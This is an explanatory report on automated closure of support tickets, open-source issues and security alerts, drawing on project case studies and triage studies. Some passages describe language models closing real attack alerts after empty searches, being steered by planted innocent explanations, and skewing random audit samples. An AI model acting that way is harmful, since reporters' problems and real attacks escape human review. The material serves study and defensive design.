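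If the desk cuts the time allowed for reopening a ticket from 14 days to three, fewer people will reopen theirs, and the reopening rate will fall even though the closures are no better. The rate also excludes people who submit a new ticket instead of reopening the old one. To count them, the desk can look for new tickets from the same person about the same problem within, say, 30 days.

Sensitive tickets hardly affect the reopening rate. In the earlier example, the 6,000 tickets that the desk closed automatically each month included six unflagged sensitive ones. If all six reporters objected, the rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points, and if all six were too afraid to object, the desk would notice nothing. To find such errors, the desk has to check closed tickets directly, either by auditing a sample or by using cases whose right answer is already known, as in tests on security alerts.

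### What public issue trackers can show

Companies rarely publish what happens to their closed tickets, so the best available evidence comes from open-source software projects. Their users report faults in public trackers, where tickets are called issues. Anyone can read the issues and the closing comments, and often the scripts that close issues.

Issues on these trackers differ from service desk tickets. Most concern faults in one product and contain nothing confidential, and the product's maintainers usually owe the reporter no service. Many users may share a fault, so any of them can object if a project wrongly closes an issue. At the service desk, only Elena and a few staff can see her ticket, and she depends on the employer that runs the desk. Public trackers are therefore likely to reveal more wrong closures than a service desk would.

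Projects used simple bots for this long before they used language models. A stale bot measures how long an item has been inactive, posts a warning and later closes the item without judging its content. Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, studied 20 large projects. They looked at pull requests, which are code changes that contributors offer to a project, and compared the year after each project adopted the bot with the year before:

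Y = β₀ + β₁ × (months since start) + β₂ × (1 after adoption, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since adoption) + controls

Here Y is a monthly figure such as the number of pull requests closed, β₁ is the trend before the bot, β₂ is the jump at adoption, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The researchers then compared the model's prediction with a continuation of the old trend.

In the first month, projects closed 15% more pull requests than expected from the earlier trend. By the end of the year, however, they had closed 10% fewer overall and accepted 24% fewer. Accepted pull requests received their first review 21% sooner, which supports the claim that clearing a backlog helps people concentrate. But 14% fewer contributors were active each month, and the bot intervened more in novices' work.

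All 20 projects adopted the bot, so the study has no comparison group, and something else may have driven contributors away. Offering code also differs from asking for help. Still, the fall in activity is consistent with the worry that people will stop contributing if a bot closes their submissions. Projects with larger backlogs did not use the bots more aggressively, which weakens the usual justification for them. How often a bot intervened depended mainly on how short an inactivity period the project had set.

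One of the 20 projects, the business software ERPNext, switched off its stale bot for issues after a user objected. In *Please stop automatically closing GitHub issues*, the user argues that closing an issue without working on it makes a team look more active than it is. In *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, an open-source developer who reports faults in the web framework Rails objects to the project closing issues after three months of inactivity, even when a second person had reproduced the fault. The developer would rather Rails kept its backlog visible, and expects closed issues to lead to duplicates because later users cannot find the earlier report.

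### How Next.js closed 1,462 issues

Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, had 3,109 open issues in January 2025. Its maintainers first tried a timer that warned people and then closed any issue inactive for two years, later cut to 18 months. The backlog had fallen to 2,244 by 10 August 2026, but Hernanz (2026) acknowledges in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that the timer had also closed reports the project should have kept. An inactive issue might describe a fault that someone has since repaired, or a real fault that nobody has looked at again.

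The maintainers then built an AI agent to research every open issue. For each one, the agent did the following:

1. It read the discussion and checked which versions the project still supported.
2. It searched related issues, code changes, releases and documentation.
3. Where necessary, it tried to reproduce the fault on the reported version, the latest stable release and the newest test version.
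4. It looked for evidence against its own first conclusion.

The agent then gave a confidence score with its evidence, such as a link to the code change that fixed the fault. Failing to reproduce a fault was not enough to recommend closure. An investigation took 30 minutes on average, so the backlog took about 1,100 hours of the agent's time, but the maintainers ran up to 200 investigations at once.

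The agent could not close issues or post comments. Maintainers read the evidence for each result and made the decision themselves. This limits the damage if an issue contains instructions meant to mislead the model, although a maintainer who trusts the summary too readily could still repeat the model's mistake.

By 4 September, the project had closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review. The agent assigned these reasons:

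| Reason | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

Only 37% of the closures were based on a known fix. Many of the others were dismissals or duplicates, which the reporter has much more reason to dispute.

Users reopened three of the 1,462 issues, or 0.2%. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most decisions were right. They may well have been, but the maintainers' checks of the sources behind the agent's results are better evidence of that. Users had 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened, and that period had not yet ended for issues closed after 21 August. Some people who had reported old issues had probably moved on to other work. Three reopenings would imply about six wrongly closed issues if half of the affected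 users objected, but about 60 if only one in 20 did.

The maintainers have since let the agents close the clearest cases without waiting for a person. When the first agent gives a score of at least 80, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the issue open. If both recommend closure, a separate program closes it, up to a limit of 25 a week. If the first agent were wrong about 4% of such issues and the second caught three-quarters of those errors, the project would, at that limit, wrongly close about one issue a month, compared with one a week without the second agent. The improvement would be smaller if both agents tended to overlook the same evidence. Hernanz gives no results for this stage, which had just begun.

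### The alleged loop in the Claude Code tracker

The tracker for Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, received about 2,000 new issues a week in early 2026. A user called azkore (2026), in *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale*, alleges that its bots trap reports of unfixed faults in a loop:

1. A user reports a fault.
2. A model finds an earlier report of the same unfixed fault and posts a comment that names it.
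3. Three days later, a script closes the new report as a duplicate, unless its author has given the comment a thumbs-down.
4. Seven days after that, another script locks the report, so nobody can add to it.
5. The fault remains, the user reports it again, and the model matches the new report to the locked one.

As azkore discloses, Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, did the research and wrote the analysis, so the claims need checking. The arithmetic is correct, and bots account for 49% to 71% of all closures if the labels on closed issues are reliable. But a label does not record who closed an issue, so even 49% is an estimate.

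Anthropic's public scripts confirm part of the mechanism. They close issues after set periods, except those with at least ten upvotes. In the notes on its code changes, Anthropic acknowledges two faults. People who filed issues used to see only an unexplained label until a closing comment arrived days later. The script also closed issues even after people had answered the warning, because it checked only the date of the label. Anthropic added explanatory notices and made the script skip any issue that a person had commented on after it was labeled. These changes make timed closure fairer, but the notes do not cover locking, so it is unclear whether the loop still exists.

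The analysis is weakest on how often the loop occurs. Its main example is a group of 12 reports about saved sessions that lost their names. Four were closed as duplicates, but five were still open in mid-March, including one with 20 comments, so users could still discuss the fault. The analysis also does not follow any single report through all five steps. It shows that the loop is possible and that no known member of Anthropic's staff had publicly replied to any of the 12 reports, but it cannot show what staff were doing internally. An Anthropic engineer did respond to a related report in February and promised to raise it with the team, but the company does not appear to have answered the analysis itself.

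A service desk could create the same loop with the accountant's VPN. If the desk wrongly closes her first ticket and the model matches her second ticket to it, the software may treat the repeated complaint as proof that the desk has already handled the problem. A desk can prevent this by merging tickets only into open ones. A match with a closed ticket should instead alert a person that the first repair may have failed.

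Other projects let people get a closed issue reopened. The bot of Task Master, an AI tool for planning software projects, tells the author of a supposed duplicate to reopen the issue or create a new one. The team behind the code editor Zed lets people comment on issues its stale bot has closed, and promises to reopen an issue if someone names a version in which the fault occurs. Zed's *Track duplicate bot effectiveness* script compares the duplicate bot's suggestions with the later outcomes of issues.

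### OpenClaw's mass closures

The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, let a bot called ClawSweeper close issues. Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* reports that the bot ran up to 50 copies of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at once and took at most ten minutes on each item. Reviewing 4,000 issues at three minutes each would take a person 200 hours, so the maintainers could hardly have checked each closure that day.

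OpenClaw's own figures suggest closures on a large scale but do not confirm the 4,000. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) listed 15,595 closed records on 1 May, compared with 7,685 open ones. These records include pull requests as well as issues, and the bot did not close all of them. Of the 15 most recent closures on the dashboard, 11 carried the note "closed externally after review", which suggests that someone else closed them. (All 15 came from one of the project's smaller trackers, so that share may not be typical.)

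The bot may close an item only for reasons on a fixed list, which according to Machine Heart includes duplicates, features that already exist and faults that the bot cannot reproduce. Failure to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence than Next.js requires, since the model may have set up the test wrongly. The best closures on the list are based on a specific fix. Reece (2026) quotes OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, who says that after a fix, the bot will eventually find the six-month-old issue and close it "with an exact reference". The reporter can use that reference to check whether the fix covers the same fault.

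ClawSweeper closes an item only if nothing has changed since the review, confidence is high and the project's policy allows it. The copies of Codex that review issues have no credentials to close anything, and fixed scripts do that instead, according to OpenClaw's instructions for the bot. A service desk could separate review from closure in the same way, using a script that never closes a ticket from an excluded class, however confident the model is.

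### Conditions for safe closure

A desk can reasonably let software close a ticket if it meets four conditions.

**The ticket is not in an excluded class.** The desk should exclude from automatic closure every mandatory class in the routing table, every ticket that a rule or the model has flagged at any point, and tickets about newly introduced systems. As with routing, the model may keep a ticket open but must not remove an exclusion. The script should check the exclusions again just before closure, in case a later message means that one now applies.

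Before closing a ticket automatically, the desk needs positive evidence of a fix, meaning an observation that would have been different if the problem had remained. For the accountant, that could be a log showing that her VPN stayed connected for three working days. Silence from the user is not enough, and neither is a model's statement that its answer was correct. Evidence that a request succeeded also does not prove that the desk should have granted it, because an impostor can log in after a password reset as easily as the real owner.

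**The reporter gets a usable notice.** The notice should explain what the desk believes it has fixed, when the ticket will close and how to object. It has to arrive through a channel the reporter can still use, so an employee without access to her email may need a phone call. The period should start only when the reporter can test the repair, which is 2 November for Ruth.

**An objection reaches a person.** Any reply should reopen the ticket with its original date, and the reporter shouldn't need to use a special word or form. The reopened ticket should go to someone who can overrule the model, not back to the model that proposed closure. If the reporter writes after the deadline, the desk should link the new ticket to the old one and show both to a person. When the desk closes a ticket with duplicates attached, everyone who reported a duplicate should get the same notice and the same right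 to object.

The example tickets would then end differently:

| Ticket | May software close it? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's VPN | Yes | The log shows a stable connection, and she has had time to object |
| Ruth's screen reader | No | Ruth has used the program and confirms to the person who installed it that it works |
| Daniel's access | No | A person checks that his access ended on Friday at 4 p.m. and no earlier |
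| Elena's mailbox | No | Someone outside Mark's team has investigated and told her the result in person |

The fourth condition adds little work. If reporters object to 2% of the desk's 6,000 automatic closures, a person has 120 replies to read each month, which takes six hours at three minutes each. If a ticket does not meet the conditions, the desk can leave it resolved or move it to the waiting list until a person has time to decide.

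## Evidence from security alerts closed by AI

Issue trackers can show that software closes some reports wrongly, but they cannot provide a miss rate because nobody knows the right answer for every closed issue. Security alerts can provide that rate. An alert is an automatic message that something on a company's network looks suspicious, such as a login from an unusual place. Security analysts read each alert and either close it or escalate it for investigation.

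Large teams receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which almost 99% were false alarms. Companies therefore have a strong reason to let software close alerts. Researchers can stage an attack on a simulated network and record which log entries it produced, so they know which closures were wrong even if nobody complained.

### What carries over to tickets

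Closing security alerts resembles closing tickets. The software reads a short text, looks for context in other systems and decides whether anyone needs to act. Cases that matter are rare, and a closed alert normally gets no further attention.

The evidence for a security alert is usually in logs that a model can search, but no log records whether an employee has resigned or is about to lose their job. One attack can also set off dozens of alerts, so a team that misses one may catch the next, whereas an employee may submit only one ticket. However, the employee can object if the desk closes that ticket, while an alert has no reporter to object.

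Miss rates for alerts therefore do not predict miss rates for tickets. But a model that stops searching security logs too early may well do the same with a mail log.

### Five methods on 1,247 alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, a test built from recordings of a simulated company network. Over four days, an attacker scanned the web server for hidden directories and weak points, among other things. The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The model received one alert at a time and could search the logs for related alerts, users and addresses before closing or escalating it.

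The model was GPT-4.1, in a version from April 2025. The researchers organised its work in five ways:

| Method | What the model does | Attack alerts it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Searches step by step, choosing each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
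| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from totals and scores in the paper.)

More computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

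However, most of the attack alerts were recognisable, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five methods. Wei and colleagues' system runs several checks on an alert and escalates it if any check finds a problem. Applying this rule to the five methods would have cut the misses to 26, or 11.6%, but it would also have sent analysts 143 false alarms.

### Empty searches

The researchers then found that the model closed attack alerts more often when its searches had returned no records. With ReAct, it closed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search had returned something. With Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result shows only that the search found nothing, perhaps because the model chose the wrong search term or too short a period.

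Across the five methods, the model closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving any records. It was right in 937 cases, but the other 211 (18.4%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after only empty searches was about as likely to belong to the attack as one picked at random.

A service desk could easily make this mistake with the accountant's VPN. Finding no disconnections in the log is much weaker evidence than finding three days of recorded connection, because the log may list her laptop under a number instead of her name.

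### Self-review and effort

Two of the methods had the model review its own decision, and both made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In 74 of those changes, the model had retrieved no new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong.

The harm differed between the two methods. Self-Refine mainly turned correct closures into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65 and wasted analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification turned many correct escalations into closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. A desk that adds a self-review step should count the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces separately for closures and escalations.

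The model also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and in four of the five methods, fewer searches returned results before a closure than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Part of this difference is expected, because a search that finds signs of an attack counts as successful and leads to escalation. But none of the methods required the model to search further when it found nothing.

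### A separate challenge before closure

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides the work among three copies of the model and an ordinary program:

1. The "Strategist" decides what to search for. The program runs the searches and records every result, including the empty ones.
2. The Strategist proposes a decision and cites the evidence for it.
3. The "Adversary" receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for gaps that could change it.
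4. The "Judge" decides, or orders another round of searches. There can be three rounds at most.

The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closure. An empty search alone does not meet this standard.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier methods. Only 12 of the 230 were false alarms. AIDA made an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so 10,000 alerts would cost roughly $1,100.

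The separate challenge mainly spared analysts work and probably did not help the system catch more attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a wrong escalation to a correct closure. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. However, it raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system. The second agent at Next.js, by contrast, is meant to stop wrong closures.

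Most of the fall in misses seems to come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions describe closure as the higher-stakes decision and tell it to try other search terms when a search returns little. They also warn that an alert without supporting events may still be harmful, because its text may be the only sign of an attack. The paper reports no test of the five earlier methods with these instructions. Such a test could show whether a desk needs the extra agents or just better instructions.

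### An easy set of attacks

Two rules that detect faulty requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this test and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A fixed policy of escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have been sure in advance that this policy would work, since faulty requests often have innocent causes. Still, AIDA's 3.1% miss rate mostly reflects its performance on one kind of alert. It missed four of the five alerts from the two rarest stages of the attack.

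AIDA may also have had an advantage over the other methods because the researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack.

In a second simulated attack with more varied methods, AIDA reviewed 337 alerts. It missed one of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan. The search found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted the closure. Separating the agents didn't prevent the error because all three relied on the same incomplete search.

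The choice of model also matters. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as it did with GPT-4.1. But with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA closed 91% of the attack alerts.

### Zero misses as a condition

AIDA's instructions treat a miss as worse than a false alarm, but they set no limit on misses. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, set one. Their system writes instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that handles one kind of alert at a large company. It looks for the instructions that

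maximise accuracy, subject to recall = 100%

on 100 old alerts. The model drafts instructions from these alerts, applies them and revises them after errors, with missed threats taking priority. Finally, the system keeps the most accurate version that missed no threat. If no version qualifies, people go on handling all the alerts.

Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind. The results below are averages of three runs, and the last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

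| Kind of alert | Threats among the 100 old alerts | Threats among the 150 later alerts | Later threats missed | Harmless later alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 66 | None | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 19.3% | 76% |
| Theft of password data | 8 | 19 | None | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 | None | 98% |

Instructions that had missed no threats in old alerts about suspicious programs missed almost one in five in new alerts. Requiring a perfect record on old alerts still seemed to help, since the recall of a rival method without that requirement fell from 99.2% on the old alerts to 58.0% on the new ones.

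The last row has the best result but is the weakest evidence, because it covers only five threats. A system that misses one threat in five would catch all five about a third of the time. The test on old alerts has the same weakness. Instructions that miss a fifth of all threats would pass a test with eight threats 17% of the time, and a system that tries many versions of the instructions is more likely to find one that passes by luck.

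Phishing accounted for the most threats in the later test, and people still had to read about 81% of the phishing alerts to avoid missing any. A service desk with a similar result for misconduct reports might accept that workload, but people would still be doing most of the review.

### Six months at Sophos

The systems described so far worked on recorded alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closed live alerts at Sophos, a company that monitors other companies' networks.

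AACT uses a statistical model built from many small decision trees, not a language model, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate a new alert. It calculates the model's inputs, such as how often analysts have investigated the same kind of alert at the same client in the past day, week and month, and how long ago that kind last appeared. If the estimated probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert.

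In six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated its miss rate at 1.36% by sending people a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. They calculated that this amounted to less than one wrong closure per client per week.

Even a low miss rate can produce many wrong closures. Analysts had investigated about 13% of the alerts in a set of 1.2 million from Sophos. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, a miss rate of 1.36% would mean roughly 5,700 wrong closures, or more than 200 a week across all clients.

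Most of them did little harm because the same incident set off other alerts, which AACT passed on to analysts. Turcotte and colleagues report only two exceptions, both caused by analysts mislabelling earlier alerts. A service desk that closed a complaint like Elena's could not count on other tickets to bring the same problem to its staff.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

| System | How researchers knew which alerts mattered | Missed | Alerts sent to people |
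|---|---|---|---|
| Five methods with GPT-4.1 | They staged the attack | 40.4–70.2% | 8.5–14.0% |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | They staged the attack | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| REFINE, later alerts | Analysts' decisions | 0–19.3% | 5–81% |
| AACT at Sophos | Analysts' decisions | 1.36% | 39% |

These rates measure different things. In a staged attack, a miss is an alert that actually belonged to the attack, while for REFINE and AACT it is an alert that analysts would have escalated or investigated. If Sophos's analysts habitually ignored a certain kind of attack, AACT would learn to close those alerts, and those closures would count as correct in the sample.

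Unlike GPT-4.1, AACT could also use analysts' decisions about the same client from the past month, which might show, for example, that the client's scanner keeps setting off harmless alerts. The five methods had to infer what was normal from the logs. A service desk has a history of such decisions for VPN faults, but hardly any for complaints about its own administrators.

The miss rate also depends on the threshold. Sophos could choose how many misses to accept and leave the doubtful alerts to people. When Turcotte and colleagues ran AACT with a 50% threshold on data from the same family of simulated networks as ALERT-BENCH, it missed 9.03%. A crude baseline that used only the past share of attacks in each category missed 12.44%. This supports the suspicion that the simulated attacks are easy to recognise for any system that has seen labelled examples.

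An independent simulation also found high miss rates, which suggests that the problem is not limited to ALERT-BENCH or GPT-4.1. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models triage alerts on a simulated network modelled on Google's. The models removed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks they were shown. They removed more attacks when the attacker planted innocent explanations in text that the model would read. This trick should be easier at a service desk, where an impostor controls the whole message.

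Canale then limited what the model could close. A fixed policy sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated worlds, Google's Gemini 4 closed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgment. In three new worlds it closed four. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, much as a mandatory routing rule protects a ticket whatever the model makes of it. (The complete system still found only 61% of the attacks in the first three worlds, because its earlier stages had lost the rest.)

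### Why closing needs stronger evidence than escalating

When a desk escalates a routine ticket by mistake, a person can correct it in three minutes, but when it closes a sensitive one, the inquiry ends and nobody looks for the evidence that would reveal the error. A system trained on its own closures might also learn to treat its mistakes as correct, so Turcotte and colleagues leave AACT's closures out of its training data.

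The handover rule shows how much stronger the evidence for closure has to be. Let L compare how often a finding turns up in sensitive tickets with how often it turns up in routine ones:

L = P(finding | sensitive) / P(finding | routine)

odds after the finding = odds before × L

On the hypothetical desk, 1% of tickets are sensitive, or odds of 1 to 99. The model may act alone only if the risk that a ticket is sensitive is at most 0.125%, or odds of 1 to 799. A finding therefore justifies closure only if L is at most 99/799, or about one eighth, which means the finding is at least about eight times as common among routine tickets as among sensitive ones. Escalation needs no finding, because the ticket's initial 1% risk is already above the threshold.

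An empty search rarely comes close to that standard. In ALERT-BENCH, the odds that an alert belonged to the attack were 225 to 1,022 before any search and 211 to 937 among alerts closed without a single record, so L was about 1.02.

Suppose a model checks Elena's mailbox for unfamiliar logins and finds none. Mark, the mail administrator, may be able to read her messages without logging in as her. The search would then find nothing whether or not he is reading them, so L is close to 1 and the result provides almost no evidence either way. The model should record the question as open and leave the ticket to a person.

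AIDA does not go quite this far, since its Judge escalates an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack. This reduces false alarms, but the Judge has no clear rule for cases where the last round produces no good evidence either way. In those cases, the default for a sensitive class of tickets should be escalation.

One objection is that people who receive too many escalations start to miss things themselves. Turcotte and colleagues defend their 1.36% partly on this ground, though they don't measure how much analysts' errors increase as the queue grows. The objection is a good reason to look for tickets where strong evidence is easy to get, such as the accountant's VPN fault. But tickets like Elena's are too few to fill anyone's queue, so it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence for them.

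## Checking tickets that no person has seen

Strong evidence makes wrong closures rarer, but a desk still has to find out how many occur. Sensitive tickets hardly affect the reopening rate, and normally nobody looks at a ticket after software has closed it. The desk therefore has to have a person read a sample of the tickets closed by software.

### What the desk never learns

A service desk learns for certain whether a ticket was sensitive only if a person looks into it. This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label (a recorded right answer). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes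 a closer parallel, a child protection hotline whose staff learn the outcome only for calls they decide to follow up.

A model trained on such records answers the wrong question. Applied to tickets, the distinction in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) is between

P(sensitive | text) and P(sensitive | text, a person chose to review the ticket)

The desk needs the first probability, but its records only support an estimate of the second.

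On the hypothetical desk, reviewers recognise 72 of the 100 sensitive tickets each month. The filter doesn't flag 10, and reviewers overlook 18, so 28 sensitive tickets enter the archive as routine. If the desk retrains its model on the archive, the model learns to treat such tickets as routine. It may then miss more of them, which adds more wrong labels.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes this problem at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. A model screens posts for a quality problem, and people review the posts it escalates but only a sample of those it passes. When the researchers retrained the model on its own recorded errors and let the lower-scoring half of posts pass, it missed 72% of the bad ones. Passing half the posts at random would have missed 50%. A model retrained on a representative selection missed 16%.

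That comparison covers one month and one kind of problem, so a desk may still benefit from retraining. In repeated monthly tests, a model that never changed missed 21.7% of bad posts on average, while one retrained each month on a controlled mixture of representative, recent and borderline posts missed 13.3%. The mixture's share of bad posts had to stay close to the natural share.

### What a clean sample proves

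An audit sample is a set of tickets that the desk draws after they have been handled, for a person to check. Suppose the desk checks 300 of its 6,000 automatic closures and finds no sensitive tickets. If a share p of all closures were sensitive, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is still about 5%, so the desk cannot confidently rule out a rate of 1%, or 60 sensitive tickets.

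The general form is the rule of three. If n random checks find nothing, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about

3 / n

In the example, six sensitive tickets close automatically each month, a rate of 0.1%. A sample of 300 would miss all six about 74% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the desk would need to check about 3,000 tickets and find no sensitive ones, which would take 150 hours at three minutes per ticket. It could spread the checks over ten months, as long as neither the model nor the tickets change much in that time.

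Finding no sensitive tickets in a sample is also weak evidence if the checkers miss some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before concluding anything from a count of zero. If the desk's checkers recognise 80% of sensitive tickets, 300 checks count as only 240, and the upper limit rises from 60 tickets to 75.

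The sample has to be random, and an ordinary program should draw it. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked four language models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. Three picked almost none, and GPT-6 Sol picked mainly requests with low identification numbers. Someone who controlled those numbers could have avoided review.

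### Checking risky tickets more often

A desk can find more misses with the same number of checks by sampling riskier groups more heavily. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 closures look riskier, because the model rated them just below its cut-off or because they changed someone's access, and these 600 include five of the six sensitive tickets. If the desk checks 200 of the 600 and 100 of the other 5,400, it will find 1.7 sensitive tickets on average, compared with 0.3 in a simple random sample of 300.

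The desk then has to weight the result back. If q is the chance that a ticket had of being checked, each sensitive ticket found counts as 1/q tickets:

estimated sensitive closures = Σ (1 / q)

Each checked ticket from the risky group counts as 600/200 = 3 tickets, and each one from the rest counts as 5,400/100 = 54. If the checkers find two sensitive tickets in the risky group and none elsewhere, the estimate is six. Without weights, the estimate would be 40, which is 2/300 of all 6,000 tickets.

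The drawback is a weaker check on the other tickets. If reviewers check 100 tickets in the larger group and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate there is still 3%, or 162 tickets. A single miss in that sample would add 54 to the estimate. Gao and colleagues use the same weighting and cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can also make the miss rate look lower than it is.

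Spot checks can also adjust the handover threshold automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people check every decision whose confidence is below the threshold and a random few above it. If the desk accepts that 10% of errors escape and spot-checks 5% of the decisions above the threshold, each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1 steps, and each error found above it raises it by 17 steps. The increase is much larger because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors.

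The method guarantees that the share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1 / step size + 1 / spot-check rate) / number of errors

With a step size of 0.01 and 100 sensitive tickets a month, this limit is 120 percentage points after one month, which guarantees nothing. It falls to 10 points after a year. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare, and they assume that the person checking never misses an error. The method therefore suits common errors, such as wrong categories, better than sensitive tickets.

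### Who may read the sample

An audit gives a ticket another reader, which matters if the ticket is Elena's complaint about Mark. If the desk chooses two checkers who already handle restricted queues, nobody needs new access. Before a checker opens a ticket, a program compares the names in it with the checker's name and team. The checker then sees one ticket at a time, without attachments, and loses access after recording a decision. The audit record should include the ticket number and the decision, but not the ticket's text. If a ticket turns out to be sensitive, the checker restricts it and someone contacts the person who filed it.

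An outside auditor can use the logs to check how long each ticket already in a restricted queue waited, who opened it and whether a notification quoted its text, all without reading the ticket. The queue's deputy should judge whether the handler made the right decision, because that requires reading the ticket.

If auditors examine the mail team's work only after someone complains, Mark can guess from an audit that there has been a complaint. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proves that audits drawn uniformly at random reveal nothing about reports, because the selection doesn't depend on them. The desk can still check risky classes more often if it fixes the rates in advance and doesn't raise them in response to a complaint. An urgent complaint needs its own investigation, since a random audit may not reach Mark's team for months.

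### Five stages of a launch

A desk can limit the harm from undiscovered misses by giving the model more freedom in stages. The figures below suit the example desk, and other desks would need their own.

| Stage | What the model does | Test to pass | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sorts old tickets, and nobody acts on the result | Flags 90% of the sensitive tickets | A change to the model lowers that share |
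| Shadow running | Sorts live tickets, while people decide without seeing its output | Recall is as good as in replay | It misses a kind of ticket that replay did not include |
| Suggestions only | Proposes a category and a queue | Staff correct 80% of deliberately wrong suggestions | That share falls below 80% |
| Limited action | Closes one low-risk class, such as VPN faults | 2,400 checked closures include no sensitive ticket | It closes one sensitive ticket |
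| Wider action | Takes on one more class at a time | Each new class passes the earlier tests | Any class fails a repeated test |

Stepping back means returning to the previous stage, or changing the model if it is still in replay. The desk should write these conditions down before the launch, because once there are savings, people may want to defend them.

Replay takes little effort, but old labels can be wrong. If Mark's team once closed a complaint like Elena's as an email fault, a model that flags it will seem wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person who decided may also have known things that the record leaves out. For example, a technician may have treated a request like the one about Daniel as urgent because the department head phoned. Ndichu and colleagues add that labels made by tired analysts may contain their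 biases. Two people should therefore relabel a set of old tickets without seeing the original decisions. The test tickets should also be newer than those the model learned from, as they will be in real use.

Small test sets provide little evidence here too. Before launching TickIt, Liu and colleagues had 148 tickets labelled by hand, and about 30% of them, or 44, deserved escalation. A model that caught all 44 could still miss almost 7% of new tickets that deserve escalation. Liu and colleagues also used the labelled tickets to adjust the model's instructions, so a good score on them would have been weak evidence of how well the model would handle new ones.

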